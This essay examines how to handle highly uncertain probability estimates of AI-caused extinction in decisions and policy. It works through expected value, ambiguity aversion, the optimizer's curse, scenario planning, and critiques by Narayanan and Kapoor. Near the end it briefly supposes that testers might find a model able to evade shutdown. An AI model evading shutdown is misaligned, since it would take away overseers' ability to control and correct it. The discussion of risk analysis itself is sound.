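Using ranges also has the strange consequence that new evidence can turn an exact probability into a wide range. Roger White's *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010) gives an example. A friend who knows whether some claim is true writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side, and paints over the original markings. The coin is tossed and lands with the claim showing, so it has landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. Someone whose range for the claim was 10% to 90% must now have the same range for heads, although her probability for heads was exactly 50% before the toss. She would have ended up with the same range if the denial had landed face up, so she could foresee that looking at the coin would make her less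 sure about heads. Joyce accepts this result because he thinks heads has become tied to a claim she knows little about, so her belief about heads should be equally vague.

Evidence may never narrow the range of probability estimates for existential risk. If everyone agrees that some news multiplies the odds by three, a range from 1% to 20% becomes 2.9% to 42.9%, which is higher but just as wide in log-odds. The range narrows only when the views at its two ends imply different probabilities for the evidence, and views about extinction rarely imply different predictions that anyone can check soon. The search for cruxes in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk had the same problem.

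To express doubt about a probability, the physician Gregory Lewis recommends stating a single best estimate without rounding it and adding how resilient it is. For example, someone might give famine in South Sudan a 12% chance this year and add that she expects her estimate would move by about six percentage points if she studied the question for another five hours. Or she might add the range in which she expects the median superforecaster's estimate to fall. Rounding 12% to 10% would discard a sixth of the estimated risk and carry that error into any calculation of the value of preventing famine.

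*Communicating Uncertainty* reports that some experts think it wrong to state their uncertainty explicitly because doing so conveys more precision than they have. Lewis's suggestion addresses that worry only if the listener hears both the figure and the warning. A stranger told "12.4%" may assume that the speaker has studied famine in detail, and others may repeat the figure without the warning.

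A statement of resilience also can't show how arbitrary the number was. If no useful evidence is coming, a 10% estimate of extinction is highly resilient by Lewis's measure, even if the forecaster could as easily have settled on 3% or 25%. Joyce's ranges suit that case better. The forecaster could also report the number, its resilience, and the range of answers she thinks the evidence allows, without claiming that the range is her belief.

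*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers commonly have to work with probabilities that are imprecise, contested and drawn from experts' qualitative judgements. According to the paper, they have no alternative when a choice is unavoidable, because doing nothing is also a choice.

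## Should a shaky estimate count for less in decisions?

People who doubt an estimate still have to decide what to do about the risk. Suppose a government counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000 units, and a policy that costs 20 units would halve the risk. Officials think the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 20%.

| | If the risk is 1% | If the risk is 20% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the policy | 10 | 200 | 105 |
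| Expected loss with the policy, including its cost | 25 | 120 | 72.5 |
| Gain from the policy | −15 | +80 | +32.5 |

The standard rule, expected value, is to choose the option with the best average result. Officials who follow it adopt the policy and gain 32.5 on average. The average risk of 10.5% already accounts for their doubt. Officials who prepare for the worst case also adopt the policy, because their expected loss is 120 with it and 200 without it. Officials who act only on the lowest credible risk reject the policy, because their expected loss is 25 with it and 10 without it.

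The policy breaks even at a risk of 4%, where halving the risk saves exactly 20. The officials therefore need to know only whether their average is above 4%, not its precise value. It is above 4% unless they give the 20% figure less than about a 16% chance. The most they would pay to halve the risk depends heavily on the rule they follow. It is 52.5 under expected value, 100 if they prepare for the worst case, and 5 if they act only on the lowest credible risk.

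The best-known argument for expected value comes from Savage. He proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if she gave each event a single probability and maximised expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how good or bad the possible outcomes would be. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) apply this rule to advanced AI by calculating how much a benevolent planner would pay to avoid human extinction after an AI takeover. They find that even an unlikely catastrophe justifies large investments in safety research. If the planner can't reduce the risk to zero, she may prefer not to develop the technology.

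The main objection is that the rule gives a precise answer even when nobody has measured the inputs, and the probability is only one of them. If the loss were 4,000 instead of 1,000, the policy would break even at a risk of 1%. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive would justify precautions. Whether that chance justifies them depends on the size of the loss and the price of the precautions. A commenter on Hanania's essay thinks that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies. A policy that breaks even below 2% is worth adopting at either probability, but the one in the example loses 10 at 2% and gains 65 at 17%.

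Officials also have to estimate how much the policy would reduce the risk. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that this is especially hard for AI, because there is no clear baseline without mitigation. Even without the policy, companies try to make their systems controllable because customers want products that follow instructions. At an average risk of 10.5%, the policy is worth its cost only if it removes at least 19% of that risk.

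### Finding out first

Now suppose the officials can learn the true risk before they decide, at a cost of 2. If it is 20%, they adopt the policy and gain 80. If it is 1%, they reject the policy and avoid losing 15. Their average gain is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 0 − 2 = 38, compared with 32.5 for adopting the policy immediately.

This assumes that waiting adds no danger. If the delay raises the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, the gain from finding out first falls by 10 to 28, and the officials should act immediately. An increase of 0.55 points would make the two options equal. The officials should also act immediately if the delay would weaken the policy so much that it removed only 40% of the risk, because the gain from finding out first would again be 28.

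People who disagree about the speed of AI progress will therefore disagree about whether to wait, even if they agree on the probability of catastrophe. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* expects AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years and argues against putting off preparations for risks that don't seem immediate. Narayanan and Kapoor expect advanced AI to spread slowly, which would leave more time to learn.

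A study is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. Suppose a study identifies the true risk 80% of the time, whether that risk is 1% or 20%. If the result is 1%, the officials should still give 20% a one-in-five chance, and the policy would gain 0.2 × 80 − 0.8 × 15 = 4 on average. They would adopt the policy whatever the result, so the study is worthless to them. It becomes useful only if it is right more than about 84% of the time, and at 90% it is worth 2.75.

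Evidence can change an estimate a lot without changing a particular decision. The illustrative participant in the adversarial collaboration would move from 25% to either 6.2% or 29.7%, depending on one event, but should support the policy either way because both figures are above 4%.

Officials can sometimes act and investigate at the same time. If they could repeal the policy after learning that the risk was 1%, and recover 15 of the 20 they had spent, adopting it now and paying for the study would gain 35.5 on average. Waiting gains slightly more when it is safe to wait, but it leaves the risk unaddressed in the meantime.

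### When people dislike unknown probabilities

Many people treat a known 10.5% differently from a 10.5% they have averaged from two guesses. Daniel Ellsberg described this pattern in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). In his example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests they think the chance of drawing black is below one-third. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think it is above one-third. No single probability of drawing black fits both choices. This preference for known chances over unknown ones is called ambiguity aversion.

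Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned this preference into a decision rule in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-unique Prior* (1989). A person finds each option's lowest expected value across a set of probabilities, then chooses the option for which that value is highest. Suppose the officials won't treat 1% and 20% as equally likely, and say only that the 20% figure has a 30% to 70% chance of being right. Their average risk then lies between 6.7% and 14.3%. In the worst case, 14.3%, the expected loss is 143 without the policy and 91.5 with it, so they adopt it. Expected value gives the same answer, because every probability in their range is above the break-even point.

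Ambiguity aversion can also favour inaction, because a policy's effects may be harder to predict than the danger. Suppose everyone agrees that there is a 10% risk of losing 1,000, but a policy costing 20 could either lower the risk to 1% or backfire and raise it to 12%, with even odds. The expected loss is 100 without the policy. With the policy, including its cost, it is either 30 or 140, an average of 85. Expected value favours the policy, but someone who judges by the worst case will reject it. The possibility of backfire arises in the debate about AI, where Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk.

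The main objection to judging each option by its worst case is that the most alarming probability in the set can determine the decision, even if it seems unlikely to be right. If the officials admit 40% as a credible risk, the most they would pay to halve the risk rises from 100 to 200, whether they think the 40% figure has an even chance of being right or a one-in-a-thousand chance. They would have to decide which numbers are credible enough to include, which is itself a judgement about how likely the numbers are.

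### Estimates picked out because they are high

A funder has a different reason to distrust an estimate if she noticed it because it was the highest of many. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the problem. A decision-maker who uses noisy estimates to pick the best of several options will tend to be disappointed, because random error helped make that option look best. This happens even if every estimate is unbiased.

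Suppose a foundation compares ten dangers that each have a true risk of 1%. Its estimates contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, so they are often wrong by a factor of two or three. The highest estimate will typically be about 4.5%. If each danger could be halved at a cost of 20, the foundation would pay to halve the one with the highest estimate, which would waste money because the true risk is only 1%.

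In *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, recommended that donors adjust each estimate towards what they would have expected beforehand, and adjust the least reliable estimates most. This applies the correction for a noisy answer to the value of a donation. A charity that claims a thousand times the usual benefit on weak evidence might then rank below one that claims twice the usual benefit on good evidence. Karnofsky didn't conclude that donors should ignore speculative risks. He later helped to run Open Philanthropy, which became a major funder of work on the dangers of AI.

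The objection to this kind of discounting is that people can misapply it. The officials' 10.5% is the average of a low figure and a high one, so nobody chose it for being high, and discounting it again would count the same doubt twice. Selection can also lower an estimate. If an AI developer commissioned ten equally noisy assessments of a 1% risk and published only the lowest, the public would typically see about 0.2%, and discounting that figure towards zero would make the error worse. To know which way to correct an estimate, readers need to know how many estimates there were and why they are seeing this one.

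### Planning without trusting the number

Some analysts would rather not rank policies by a single probability. *We're all going to die?*, an essay on AI and international politics, distinguishes risk, where the distribution of outcomes is known, from uncertainty, where there are no past cases to build one from. It classes existential threats as uncertainty and says that giving a percentage creates an illusion of precision. It still accepts such percentages as statements of subjective confidence, and says that even tiny odds of extinction are worth discussing.

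Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the research organisation RAND developed a method for such cases in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts use a computer to test policies in many possible futures. They look for a policy that does reasonably well in most of them, find the futures in which it fails, and try to improve it. One common measure is regret, which is how much worse a policy performs than the best choice for a given future. In the example, adopting the policy has a regret of 15 if the risk is 1% and none if it is 20%. Rejecting it has a regret of 80 if the risk is 20%. Someone who wants to minimise the largest possible regret will therefore adopt the policy, without having to estimate how likely either risk figure is to be correct.

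Studying scenarios can also reveal things that an accurate number would leave out. Harford recounts a story from the strategist Kees van der Heijden about planners at a large maker of mainframe computers. They carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to what form it would take. Even a perfect forecast of the total wouldn't have shown them that the demand would come from laptops and games consoles.

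Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* similarly argues for examining particular routes to catastrophe. It discusses a 2025 RAND study that ruled out extinction through nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, though such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people or more. A government that looked only at the probability of extinction would miss this danger.

Scenario planning still requires someone to choose the scenarios. An analyst who leaves out a future in effect gives it a probability of zero, but will rarely find a policy that does well in every imaginable future. Scenarios also help less with dangers nobody has thought of, a serious limitation if the worry is a system that can plan better than its designers.

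### Ignoring very small probabilities

Expected value calculations give their strangest results when the probability is tiny and the loss is enormous. If extinction would prevent a million billion future lives, the calculation treats a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction as being as bad as a million certain deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of God's existence justifies belief because the reward is infinite.

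One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon suggested treating chances below 1 in 10,000 as zero. He reasoned that a healthy man of 56 has about that chance of dying within a day and doesn't worry about it. But whether a risk falls below the threshold depends on how people divide it up. A danger with a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring each year is always below Buffon's threshold when judged a year at a time, but over a century the chance adds up to about 0.5%, fifty times the threshold.

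Capping the value of outcomes avoids the problem without ignoring any probabilities. Enormous values also don't always favour caution. In Growiec and Prettner's model, if limitless growth brings unlimited benefits, these can outweigh the loss from extinction, and the planner may accept the risk.

The remedies matter for someone who takes the graduates' answer of 1 in 30 million seriously, but not much for the officials, whose lowest estimate is 1%. Calling a 10% estimate "Pascal's wager" is a mistake, because the wager depends on a tiny probability. Critics who think the true figure is tiny need a separate argument for that.

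### The case against using the numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the officials' calculation because they don't think anyone has a good enough reason to enter 1% or 20%. They first published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in 2024 and reissued it in autumn 2026, when they thought talk of P(doom) was influencing policy more than ever. In a new preface, they say they don't accuse forecasters of intending to mislead and generally favour quantitative forecasts. Narayanan advises the LEAP panel. Their objection is specific to forecasts of existential risk from AI.

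They consider three ways in which a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. An inductive estimate extrapolates from similar past cases, and they think there are none for extinction caused by AI. Choosing the cases always involves some judgement, but for car accidents that judgement might change an insurer's estimate by only about 20%.

A deductive estimate follows from a trusted model of how something works. In one story, Sherlock Holmes gives exactly a two-thirds chance of catching a suspect, because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts for a hidden jewel and the only thing he doesn't know is which bust contains it. Researchers have tried to model AI by assuming that it will need about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find these assumptions much weaker than those behind asteroid forecasts, and point out that they don't address whether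 people would lose control of AI.

That leaves subjective estimates, in which forecasters rely on their own judgement. In the existential risk tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times smaller. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found speculation that anyone might offer, such as the idea that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold. They also don't think a good forecasting record on other questions makes up for this. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* adds that calibration describes a forecaster's whole way of making predictions, not any single prediction.

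Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that scoring rules encourage unsure forecasters to choose the higher end of their range, because giving zero probability to an event that then happens ruins a logarithmic score. This last argument is weaker because, as they say in a footnote, a forecaster with a range of beliefs does best by reporting the mean. The mean can be well above the median, but it is also the number to use in an expected-value calculation.

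Their argument about policy applies whether or not the estimates are too high. They hold that a government must be able to explain its reasons to the people it governs, and that a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing AI models openly, for instance, would burden companies and users who could fairly ask why, and "a forecaster said 10%" would not be an adequate answer. In their view, experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then interpret as vague fears again.

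### Replies to the case

A government that refuses to use a probability still has to judge the risk. If officials reject the policy because it isn't worth 20, they are acting as if the average risk were below 4%, though they aren't committed to a particular number. Officials who reject the policy because they lack the authority to impose it are not committed to any view of the risk.

Scott Alexander argues in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that even a lightly held opinion is best expressed as a number. In his example, a forecasting team with a good record gives a president a 17% chance of impeachment, and an oil trader who uses the team's numbers will do better over many such forecasts than one who guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with him, and object only to basing policy on estimates of existential risk. Alexander's trader can also see which forecasters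 made money, but governments have no similar way to check forecasts of extinction.

Doubt about the estimates is not evidence of safety either. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for arguing that we should go ahead with AI because nobody can predict its effects. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what it would do, but that wouldn't be a reason to relax. Past cases don't settle the matter, because people can choose which ones to count. None of about a hundred major inventions has wiped out humanity, but Alexander counters that more intelligent human species repeatedly replaced their predecessors.

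The starship example shows that ignorance doesn't justify a probability near zero, but it doesn't show what the probability should be. Alexander suggests 50% for a statement one knows nothing about. That has the same problem as Ed's rule for volcanoes, because the answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. Alexander accepts that nobody is that ignorant about AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer the charge that they favour inaction by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom. They therefore examine only reasons why the estimates may be too high. But they also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A commenter on their essay pointed out that this is a confident prediction about the same uncertain future. If nobody can justify a probability of extinction, it is hard to see how anyone could justify a claim that a policy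 would raise or lower it.

Both sides can support policies that make sense at any plausible level of risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measures that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. Suppose better computer security costs 20, prevents ordinary crime worth 25, and cuts the risk of a catastrophe that would cost 1,000 by a tenth. Its expected net benefit is 6 if that risk is 1% and 25 if it is 20%, so people can support it without first agreeing on the probability.

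The commenter also asked whether policies should be good enough if the risk is high. The security measure gains 15.5 on average, less than half as much as the policy that halves the risk. A government that adopted only measures everyone could accept would leave nine-tenths of the risk in place. If the two policies work independently, adopting both would gain 42.75 on average. The dispute is therefore mostly about what a government should do after it has adopted the measures everyone accepts.

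### Who has to be convinced

How much justification an estimate needs depends on who bears the consequences of acting on it. Someone who changes careers because she puts the risk at 10% needs to convince only herself. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. It is less clear whether this should extend to an AI company deciding whether to release a dangerous model, since most of the people at risk have no say in the decision.

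A foundation making grants also doesn't force anyone to do anything. It can support many uncertain projects and expect most of them to fail, so it has less need for agreement and can reasonably act on an estimate that would not convince the public. But foundations are especially exposed to the optimizer's curse, because they compare many proposals and fund those that look best, so they have more reason than most to discount high estimates.

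Coercive laws need a justification that the people they burden can examine. Narayanan and Kapoor set a demanding standard, and applying it strictly would cause difficulties elsewhere. For example, Obama ordered the raid in Abbottabad although his officials disagreed widely about whether bin Laden was there. People who would die in a catastrophe can also reasonably object to a risk that others impose on them, so a government needs public reasons for leaving a danger alone too. The strength of this objection depends on whether a government is as responsible for the harms it fails to prevent as for the restrictions it imposes, which people dispute on many subjects besides AI.

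The standard of evidence could instead rise with the burden a policy imposes. A rule that requires companies to report accidents restricts them much less than a ban on training large models, so a government could adopt it on weaker evidence. To justify the policy in the example, officials would only have to explain why the risk is probably at least 4%, which is easier than explaining why it is 10.5%. They would still have to give the public reasons for that claim, which a survey median doesn't provide.

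### What to report with an estimate

Listeners may take a probability more seriously than the speaker intends. Valentine (2026) observes in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* that most probabilities people hear from experts, such as the chance of rain or the odds of surviving surgery, come from an established method. A client whose financial adviser told her that her portfolio had a 0.05% chance of collapse would be angry to learn that he had guessed. An AI researcher who says "20%" should therefore say that the figure is a judgement and that no reliable model exists.

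Valentine admits that people rarely include such explanations when they quote an estimate. The alternatives have drawbacks too. "A small but serious chance" leaves out the number, quoting a survey's median doesn't tell anyone what the speaker thinks, and refusing to give a number conveys very little. The most important details should therefore be in the same sentence as the number, where they are harder to cut.

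The outcome being forecast needs to match what people care about, as well as being precisely defined. Narayanan and Kapoor report that forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. They agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams.

Risk estimates are hard to compare when their deadlines change or are missing. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk 2026) gives Hubinger's estimate as more than 10% "within the next decade" and, a few lines later, as more than 10% "by 2030". If the yearly risk is constant, the shorter deadline more than doubles it. Alexander gave a 33% chance of extinction caused by AI in his reply to Cowen, and 20% by 2100 in a later essay. Because only the later figure has a deadline, readers can't tell whether he became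 less worried. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook is clearer about deadlines. Harford reports that its AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills around a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

An estimate should specify whether it assumes that governments will intervene. For a particular policy, it is better to give one probability without the policy and one with it. The officials in the example could report 10.5% and 5.25%, and readers who disagreed about the policy's effect could replace the second number.

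Forecasters who give a range should explain what it covers, since "1% to 20%" could describe the spread of expert opinion, the answers one person might give on different days, or the probabilities that fit the evidence. Policymakers can then check whether the whole range lies on one side of their threshold for acting. If it does, a more precise estimate won't change the decision.

A forecaster's account of what would change her estimate is more informative with numbers. She might put the chance of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 10%, assuming no new regulation. She might add that there is a 20% chance that testers will, by 2030, find a model able to evade shutdown, and that such a finding would raise her estimate to 25%. Her listeners can work out that her estimate should otherwise fall to about 6%, since 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 6.25% = 10%. If 2030 passes without such a finding and she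 still says 10%, they can ask her why.
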